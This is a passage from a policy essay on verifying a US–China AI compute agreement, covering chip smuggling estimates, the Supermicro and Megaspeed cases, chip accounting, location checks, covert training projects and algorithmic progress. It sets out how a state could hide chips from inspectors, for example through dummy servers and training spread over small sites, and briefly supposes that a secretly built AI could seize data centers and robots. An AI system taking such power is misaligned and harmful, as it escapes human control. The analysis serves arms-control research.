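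Until then, inspectors could rely on access instead of technology. They could stay on site permanently, and chips could be switched off when nobody can verify their use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because the operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. Governments would accept shutting down idle chips much more readily than chips their companies depend on.

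### The fear of back doors

Any device that can report on a chip might also spy on the chip's owner or switch the chip off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, which Senator Cotton's bill would require. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

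Whether or not Beijing believed the accusation, it shows how easily a government could reject monitoring features built into American chips. Washington would face a similar problem as Chinese data centers install more Huawei chips, because it would have to trust records from hardware made by a company it has sanctioned for years.

Verification advocates reply that the monitoring equipment can be separate from the AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest external devices that both sides have examined, which the two governments could design and build together. Even then, a government might worry that the other side had added hidden circuits to a chip during manufacture, since these are extremely difficult to find in an advanced chip.

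Cankaya's design tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Each government would rely only on processors made in its own country. Both sides' processors would hash the same copied traffic and compare the hashes, so neither side could falsify the result alone. The operator would also receive everything the inspectors' tap sent out, and could check that it contained only the expected hashes. The few shared parts would be simple analog components that inspectors from both countries could take apart. Cankaya thinks the whole system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

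In principle, this is a good answer to the accusation China made against Nvidia, because the system doesn't depend on anything inside the AI chips. It is less reassuring about the inspectors, who would learn where a country keeps its data centers and how large each one is. An enemy could use that information to choose targets in a war. Building the equipment jointly can't remove that risk, because inspectors have to know where the chips are to count them.

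## Could smuggled and stockpiled chips escape the count?

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be, and nobody outside China knows how many AI chips the country has. Smugglers brought in some of them. A government that expected an agreement could also hide chips it had bought or made legally before inspections began. There is more evidence about smuggling than about this kind of stockpiling, because journalists and prosecutors have spent years investigating smuggling.

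### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts smuggling into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Feith gave the Senate the same one-third share. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

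Epoch made two separate estimates and combined them. One, the diversion estimate, starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

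The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the allowance for undetected smuggling. Suppose 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China. The total would be about 190,000 H100e if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch estimates that 530,000 H100e were diverted, with a similarly wide range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another.

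The resale estimate starts from the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024 a New York Times investigation found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate of the chips that buyers import themselves. For example, 75 sellers with sales of 1,600 chips each, around the middle of Epoch's ranges for 2024, would sell 120,000 chips. If such sellers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips, the total is about 146,000. Over both years, this method gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

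Epoch averaged its two estimates and got a narrower range than either gave alone. That is reasonable only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over a billion dollars' worth of chips into China in mid-2025, and some of those may be in the same servers as in the Supermicro case. Epoch also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, although its model gives about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

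The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It covers only 2024 and puts smuggling that year at 140,000 chips, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large lots directly and ship some of them on. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these figures unreliable.

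The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the count through 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which starts from the CNAS figure for 2024.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips through 2025 | H100e through 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

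Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ more in H100-equivalents (H100e) than in number of chips because Epoch thinks smugglers moved more Blackwells. The B200, a common Blackwell, does as much arithmetic as about 2.5 H100s.

The three estimates support one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch modeled its resale estimate on it. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public.

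I don't expect better modeling to narrow these ranges enough for a verifier. Epoch's range spans 1.3 million H100e, about forty times as many as a 10^26 FLOP training run needs to finish in ninety days.

### Supermicro, Megaspeed and Huawei

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. They allege that servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that most then went on to Chinese customers, but they have put a specific value on only some of those, $510 million worth in April and May 2025. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

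The alleged cover-up matters more to a verifier than the amount. According to the indictment, in December 2025 Sun helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect machines already in China. The group also allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

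Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

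Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to check its shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was hiding some of its boxes. The Justice Department is still investigating. Singapore's police found no offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive, but investigations continue there too, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

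The investigation of Megaspeed was slow. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. A developer could have completed several ninety-day training runs, one after another, while officials were still deciding whether anything was wrong.

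According to a 2026 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Huawei used a Chinese design firm called Sophgo to get chiplets that American rules barred it from buying. TSMC made nearly three million of these chiplets, the pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations, for Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and passed them to Huawei. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for Huawei's 910B, which uses one such chiplet, they could have supplied up to a million H100e. Huawei would have needed scarce memory and packaging to finish that many processors, so the real number is probably lower. But the scheme may have given China as much computing power as all its smuggling of finished chips.

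### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material by comparing what a plant received with what it shipped and what it still has. A verifier could do the same with AI chips:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips retired − chips declared

Suppose factories have made 23 million H100e, and owners have destroyed 1 million in front of inspectors and declared a total of 21.7 million. Then 22 million should remain, so 300,000 are unaccounted for. A stock of 22 million is realistic for the end of 2025, since Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100e were 3 percent of the world's total.

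Small errors in a large total can hide a lot of chips. An error of 1.5 percent in a stock of 22 million is 330,000 H100e, more than the gap in the example, so the true number of missing chips could be anywhere from zero to 630,000. To rule out a hidden stock of 32,000, inspectors would have to keep the error below about 0.15 percent. To rule out 3,200, they would have to keep it below about 0.015 percent. The allowable error would shrink every year as the world's stock grew.

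Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Nuclear plants handle plutonium as powders and liquids, which no instrument measures perfectly, while chips can be counted exactly. With complete records to compare against, a verifier could list each missing chip and its last known owner, instead of having only an overall margin of error. This kind of comparison produced the figure of 50,000 missing chips at Megaspeed. Investigators learned from it whom to ask about the chips, though not where they were.

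The accounts would have to cover the whole world. A chip smuggled from Malaysia leaves a gap in Malaysia's records and none in China's, so a count based only on China's official imports would miss it. The United States would also have to open its companies' records to its own government and to others. If China could register smuggled chips without punishment, many of the gaps might close quickly.

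A cheating government could instead claim that chips had broken. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory at the end of 2025. If China falsely wrote off 5 percent of that in a year, it could set aside 90,000 H100e. Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken chips and match them to the register before removing them from it.

### Following chips from the factory

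This is much easier for new chips. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, and only three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several memory chips on top of one another. Inspectors at a few factories could count the processors and the memory separately, then check that the two totals matched.

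Such a check might have raised questions about Sophgo, a small firm ordering millions of chiplets for products that customers rarely saw. TSMC's records presumably listed the right number of chiplets but the wrong final user. Inspectors would have to follow the chiplets through packaging and into finished machines to find out where they went. A company would also find it hard to replace TSMC in secret, since a new factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build and needs equipment from a few suppliers.

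Once chips leave the factory, inspectors would depend on sales records to track them. The think tank CNAS recommends that sellers of restricted chips notify the American government of every export, re-export and change of owner. At present, records often stop before the final buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". The four largest American cloud companies all declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power served Chinese firms.

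Physical counts can check the records, but the Supermicro case suggests that inspectors who only read labels might accept dummy servers. Inspectors could pick servers at random and ask the owner to switch them on. If 5 percent of the servers in a warehouse were fake, testing sixty would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If all of them were fake, the first test would reveal it. Inspectors would also need to arrive with little warning and have the right to open every box, which Nvidia apparently lacked at Megaspeed.

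Older chips are harder to count. They have already passed through several owners, smugglers may have relabeled them or removed them from servers, and nobody designed them to be tracked. The best hope is a deadline for registering them, after which holding an unregistered chip would be a breach.

CNAS says production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. If that continued under an agreement, 660,000 H100e would fall from 3 percent of the world's stock to about 1 percent in a year and a third of 1 percent in two. That would make it harder for a covert project to overtake everyone else. But any of those chips that still worked after two years could be used to break a fixed cap on training runs just as easily as before.

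### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Timing a chip's replies can help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a computer in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the secret key.

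This would work well against a company like Megaspeed, whose chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. CNAS suggests requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they can import more. It would work less well inside China, because inspectors can't use a distance accurate to tens of kilometers to tell a declared data center from a secret one in the same city. A covert project could also disconnect its chips. Inspectors would know that those chips had stopped responding, which would show up in the balance, but they wouldn't know where to look for them.

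The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. As of early December 2026 it is not law. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

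The act may not require location checks. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose among several methods, including software, hardware and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so owners could move chips before the auditors came. That seems right, but the department could easily fix this itself by ordering surprise visits.

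The industry disagrees about whether location checks are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the checks, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since moved toward tracking on its own, announcing on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

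None of this was designed for an agreement with China. The act would cover American exports but not chips that stay in the United States, which Beijing would surely want to count. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain back doors. When lawmakers moved in July to add the three bills to the defense bill, Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing might respond better to a tracking system that both governments helped build.

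### Chips made in China

Tracking exports from TSMC and Nvidia would not count the chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e in total, roughly half of the computing power in the country. Huawei supplied most of this total, but nine other companies are large enough to appear in the estimate, and ChinaTalk left out several smaller ones because they publish too little about their chips.

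Even the number of Huawei AI chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million since the start of 2024, while American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The chiplets from TSMC may explain much of the difference. If so, some of the chips in ChinaTalk's count contain parts from a foreign factory whose records inspectors could check.

For now, China would struggle to make a large secret stock of AI chips. The House Select Committee reports that China's main memory company has not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory, so nearly all of the country's supply comes from abroad. China also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips. A verifier could therefore check Chinese chip production by tracking imported memory and equipment, at least until domestic suppliers catch up.

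Once they do, inspectors would need regular access to Chinese chip factories. They would have to count what each factory made, watch for production at night or under another product's name, and look for undeclared factories. A large chip factory is at least as hard to hide as a data center, but a thousand finished processors would fit in an ordinary truck. Foreign records would reveal less about production inside China than about any other way of building a hidden stock, and this production will probably matter more each year.

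### From export controls to an agreement

Smugglers have evaded American export controls on a large scale. A skeptic can fairly conclude that chips can disappear from the accounts of companies that are supposed to track them, and that a government may take a year or more to notice. But the same number wouldn't necessarily disappear under an agreement, because the conditions would be very different.

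The American government has budgeted very little for enforcing its export controls. CNAS calculates that smugglers' likely profits from just three cases were more than double the annual enforcement budget. Inside China, traders sell smuggled chips openly because Chinese law allows it. An agreement could make unregistered chips illegal there, give inspectors access, and grant owners an amnesty for chips they declare.

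The count could also include chips that export controls mostly don't cover. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100 equivalents in foreign data centers, more than the central estimates for smuggling. The House Select Committee cites a report that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was using about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider.

But rights of access can achieve little in practice. American officials already make some visits to check what has happened to chipmaking equipment sold to China. According to a letter from members of Congress quoted by the House Select Committee, these visits need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security officers. Inspections on those terms would give a covert project plenty of time to move its chips. Beijing would have to accept visits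 much closer to the surprise inspections described above.

A state would also be better at hiding chips than smugglers are. Epoch could estimate the gray market partly because sellers have to advertise, and prosecutors could build the Supermicro case partly because the people involved left records and messages. A covert project wouldn't have to advertise, and the state would control the customs officers and police who might otherwise notice. So the smuggling figures might be higher than what would escape a well-run agreement, or lower than what a determined state could hide.

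Many hawks have more faith in tracking chips than the skeptics suggest. The House Select Committee, whose purpose is competition with the Chinese Communist Party, recommends passing the Chip Security Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three chip bills, told the December hearing that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." Like Cotton, these supporters must believe the government can trace at least some chips.

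That belief doesn't commit them to supporting a treaty. An export control is useful if it makes smuggling slower and more expensive, even when many chips get through, and the United States gives up little AI development to enforce it. A verified limit would restrain American companies too, so a leak of the same size would put the United States at a greater disadvantage. The tracking would also have to work inside China, where the government that was supposed to help find the missing chips might own them. A hawk who supports the Chip Security Act can consistently oppose a treaty for these reasons, but not by claiming that nobody can trace chips.

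## How far could a covert project get with hidden chips?

Inspectors would probably miss some chips under any agreement. How much that matters depends on what a covert project could do with them before someone caught it. Published estimates of the hidden stock range from 10,000 H100e to a few million. These estimates come from people who favor an agreement and mostly expect a covert project to fail. But recent figures from Anthropic suggest that even 10,000 H100e could train a model close to today's best.

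### How many chips might stay hidden

The lowest estimate comes from a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team that drafted the treaty on superintelligence. This person expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. The range isn't based on a calculation. It allows for government chips hidden before the agreement and for gaming processors bought in bulk and adapted.

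In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree around the end of the decade to slow AI development and open their data centers to each other. The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that American officials also do their jobs well.

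Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips by looking for the giant data centers and tracing most other chips through sales records. He applies that figure both to all the world's chips and to China's alone. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the 1.5 percent not found would be 3 million. If China still held about 8 percent of the total, as it did at the end of 2025 on the previous section's estimates, 1.5 percent of its share would be 240,000.

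The group's median estimate of what China could divert, 1.5 million H100e, also seems to conflict with its scenario, in which the covert project has only about 500,000. One author has explained that the 1.5 million estimate doesn't account for detection. The 500,000 figure describes one particular project, whose planners would have reason to take fewer chips than they could, since a smaller stock is easier to hide. The two figures are 0.75 and 0.25 percent of 200 million, so both fit the published range, but the scenario's dates for the covert project depend on the smaller one.

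MIRI's guess and the AI Futures Project's range are closer than they look. The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 22,000 to 308,000 H100e, well inside MIRI's range. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from how many chips the world will have when an agreement starts.

### What the chips could compute

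An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed for a year performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The table applies that rate to stocks of different sizes, assuming all the chips are H100s.

| Hidden stock | Compute in a year | Time for one run of 10^26 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 14.5 MW |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 145 MW |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 days | 725 MW |
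| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 days | 2,200 MW |

Newer chips would need less power, but the larger stocks would still be hard to hide in one place. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said his team imagined the covert project underneath a hydroelectric power station. The dam could presumably supply electricity without a new grid connection, and the river could carry away the heat.

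The smallest stock is the most troubling for verification advocates, because it would be the easiest to hide. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, so 10,000 hidden H100s could match one of those runs in under a year. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another reader concluded that a pause like the one in Plan A could not last as long as the plan had projected.

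Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the same forum, replied that "most" probably leaves out the strongest models. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s almost two and a half years, but 100,000 could finish it in three months. His correction therefore makes the smallest hidden stock much less of a threat to verification, but changes little for larger ones.

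### Why one run is not a research program

A covert project would gain little by copying a model that everyone is allowed to use. The MIRI draft would let people keep using today's AI, and under Plan A the permitted models would keep improving. To get an advantage, the project would have to develop a model better than the permitted ones, which takes much more than one successful training run.

Most of the extra compute would go to experiments, which DeepSeek left out of its $5.6 million figure. Kokotajlo thinks leading AI companies use perhaps half their compute for research and training and the rest for customers. A covert project would have no customers, but it would still have to divide its chips between tasks. Suppose it used half for experiments, a quarter for its main training run and a quarter for running finished models. With 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more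 than three years, and a serious mistake could mean starting again. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take less than four months.

Running the finished model would be easier than training it. Nesov guesses that some recent Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each fragment of text, so producing a fragment takes about 9 × 10^11 operations. A chip running at a tenth of its peak speed could produce about 110 fragments a second. The 2,500 chips set aside in the example could therefore run some 5,500 copies of the model, each producing 50 fragments a second. If the model could do useful research, the copies could do the work of a large research staff, but they would soon produce more ideas than the project's other chips could test.

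With 10,000 H100e, a covert project could therefore produce something near today's frontier, but it would struggle to do the work needed to go much further. With 100,000, it could run a real research program by 2026 standards. MIRI's guess covers both amounts, so we can't tell from it whether the missing chips would be a minor problem or a serious threat.

### Would it take more than a decade?

In Plan A, an unrestricted race would produce superintelligence in 2031. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, when the leading labs are about a year from superintelligence. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated that the covert project would not match top human experts until about 2043, or reach superintelligence until about 2044. The reader asked why a year's work should take the covert project more than ten years, especially since it could read the research that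 Plan A would make labs publish.

The paper's answer is that compute drives most progress and the covert project has very little. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, 200 times the covert project's 500,000. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the covert project would need two centuries to do one year of that research. The paper evidently assumes a weaker relationship. Its dates are roughly what one would get if speed rose with the square root of compute, in which case a year's work would take about 14 years, although its own model is more detailed. On the same rule, a project with 1.5 million H100e would need about eight years, so the claim of more than a decade is quite sensitive to the number of hidden chips.

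In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. If those numbers are roughly right, an open breakdown of the deal is a bigger danger than a covert project. But both estimates rest on the team's judgment as well as its model, and the team has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

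A new method that needs much less compute could also make the forecast wrong. Another reader asked about a project that rushed to build an AI modeled on the brain. The team replied that such sudden jumps are rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to think a jump is unlikely in any given year, but the agreement has to last for many years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes a passage of the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Because the research is public, the scenario calls the discovery "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Since covert projects can copy methods but not chips, Plan A tries to limit this kind of help by letting legal developers add chips while restricting work on better methods.

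More generally, Kokotajlo argues that if a few hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could produce it in months with everything they have now. Anyone who fears a small secret project should therefore fear the race without an agreement even more.

His argument is a good answer to the idea that doing nothing is safe. It is less likely to persuade a hawk, who may care most about which country gets there first, because without an agreement the companies that could move that fast are mostly American.

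### A slowdown or a full stop

The time a covert project needs to become dangerous also depends on what other AI projects are doing. Under Plan A, it has to overtake legal projects that have far more chips. Under a complete halt like the one MIRI proposes, legal AI stops advancing, so even a slow covert project will eventually surpass it.

In defending the AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, one of its members wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert project little strategic advantage under that plan but might give it one under a shutdown. By 2040, a covert project under a shutdown could have made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

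A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry replied that a secretly built AI would have fewer resources to take over after a shutdown. Under Plan A, it could try to seize huge data centers and an economy full of robots. After a shutdown, it would have to build them first, and other countries would probably notice. The critic put the chance that spies would uncover the project at over 70 percent. Both arguments seem partly right. A halt makes it easier for the cheater to take the lead but harder to turn that lead into power, at least if the AI cannot do great damage with software alone.

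Inspectors would also become less sure what a hidden project could do as a halt went on. The MIRI team has considered letting international authorities run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they thought a cheater might have. Its progress would show roughly how far a covert project could have got. The team member who discussed the idea was torn, because the authorities would be doing the research that the treaty was meant to stop.

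### Training spread over many small sites

A government could divide its chips among hundreds or thousands of small sites instead of building one large secret data center. Each site would train a copy of the model on different text, and the sites would regularly combine their results over the internet. Developers have usually considered this impractical because internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center.

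The MIRI draft would require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also forbid linking smaller clusters for training, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. The results led MIRI to propose that governments also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

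The memory limit matters because older chips can have as much memory as an H100 with much less computing power. The 80-gigabyte A100, for example, matches the H100's memory but has about a third of its computing power. Under the original rule, a site could have 50 of these A100s without registering, but the memory limit reduces this to 16. A network of A100s equivalent to 10,000 H100s would then need about 2,000 sites instead of 625. MIRI calculates that in general the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and make the evader use five times as many sites.

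MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Any technician might report the operation, and inspectors who found one site might trace its internet traffic to the others, although the operator could try to disguise that traffic. If each of 30,000 sites independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the whole network, exposure within a year would be practically certain.

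But a smaller network might be enough. 10,000 H100s would fit in 625 sites, and at the same odds, the chance of exposure within a year would be only 46 percent. Slow connections between the sites would waste some computing power, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take longer than in one building or require more sites. Each site would draw about 23 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes, which is too little to detect by satellite. A state could also put the sites on military bases and staff them with soldiers, making leaks and inspections less likely. MIRI's case is therefore strong against a network of hundreds of thousands of chips but much weaker against one of 10,000.

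### How long hidden chips would last

A covert project that can't get new chips will slowly run out of working ones. The critic who favored dismantling the chip industry believed most AI chips break after about five years of use. MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

The failure rate matters a great deal over the periods the AI Futures Project has in mind. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 27,000 after thirteen years. If a twentieth failed each year, more than 250,000 would still work. With an average life of five years, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations before they wore out. That is enough for a few large training runs, but not for a long research program as well.

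The cheater could make the chips last longer by running them more gently or keeping some as spares. It could also replace them if it had a secret source, such as undeclared production in a Chinese factory. Wear therefore helps a verifier only if inspectors control new production.

### Why a late start favors the cheater

The same percentage of missing chips becomes a bigger problem every year because the world's stock is growing. One percent of that stock was about 220,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and it would be 2 million at the start of 2029 if Plan A's figures are right. Unless inspectors' ability to find chips improves as fast as the stock grows, a covert project will start with more computing power the longer governments wait.

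A covert project would also start closer to its goal if the deal came later. One of Plan A's authors has written that covert projects become much more worrying if a deal begins after AI is already doing much of the work of improving AI. By then, a cheater could copy the latest models and methods before the deal took effect and run thousands of AI researchers on its hidden chips. MIRI also argues for acting soon, because inspectors can monitor human experts while progress still depends on a fairly small number of them, but could not keep track of AIs doing the research in the same way.

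Negotiations would give a government that wanted to cheat time to prepare. The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent assumes one year of preparation, and talks between Washington and Beijing could easily last longer. A government that expected the talks to succeed could use that time to move chips out of known data centers, destroy sales records and choose reliable staff. Registering chips before serious negotiations began would leave fewer to hide. Washington could register its own companies' exports without Beijing's consent, but not chips made in China.

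Most of the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, so one advantage of waiting is that it gives verifiers time to finish them. Alexander says the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, while Harack and colleagues allowed up to five years for their own methods. But governments could pay for that work now and begin counting chips before it was finished.

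## How quickly do better algorithms weaken a compute limit?

A covert project that can't get more chips can still build more capable models by training them more efficiently, and so can a developer that obeys a cap on training runs. This is the skeptics' best objection to compute limits, and its strength depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at C FLOP and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would once have taken:

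C × g^t

To keep capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year, so after t years it would be C ÷ g^t.

If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and efficiency grows sixfold a year (g = 6), efficiency will have grown 216-fold after three years, so the cap must fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, a 100-day run at the original cap takes about 2,900 H100s. A run at the new cap takes about 13, which fit in two ordinary servers. If efficiency only doubles each year, the cap must fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run takes about 360 H100s. Satellites would miss a cluster of 13 or 360 chips, but 360 are much easier to trace through sales records.

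### Estimates of g

The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year on average. The paper puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with extra compute when the training methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data.

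The estimates behind that average vary widely. The first two Llama families give estimates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from 1, at which a cap would never weaken, to 50, at which 58 H100s could do the example run after one year.

They also estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale even if training compute stayed fixed. The best models have been gaining 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At these rates, a fixed cap on training compute would slow progress by a little less than half.

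Other estimates are both lower and higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the gains from 2012 to 2023 and finds about 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× in an earlier study of the same period. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16× to 60× a year. The last column of the table uses 16 H100s because that is the largest cluster MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites.

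| Estimate | g | H100s for the 100-day run after three years | Years until the run fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 310 | 7 |
| Earlier study of 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 130 | 5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 13 | 2.9 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 1, for 71 days | 1.9 |
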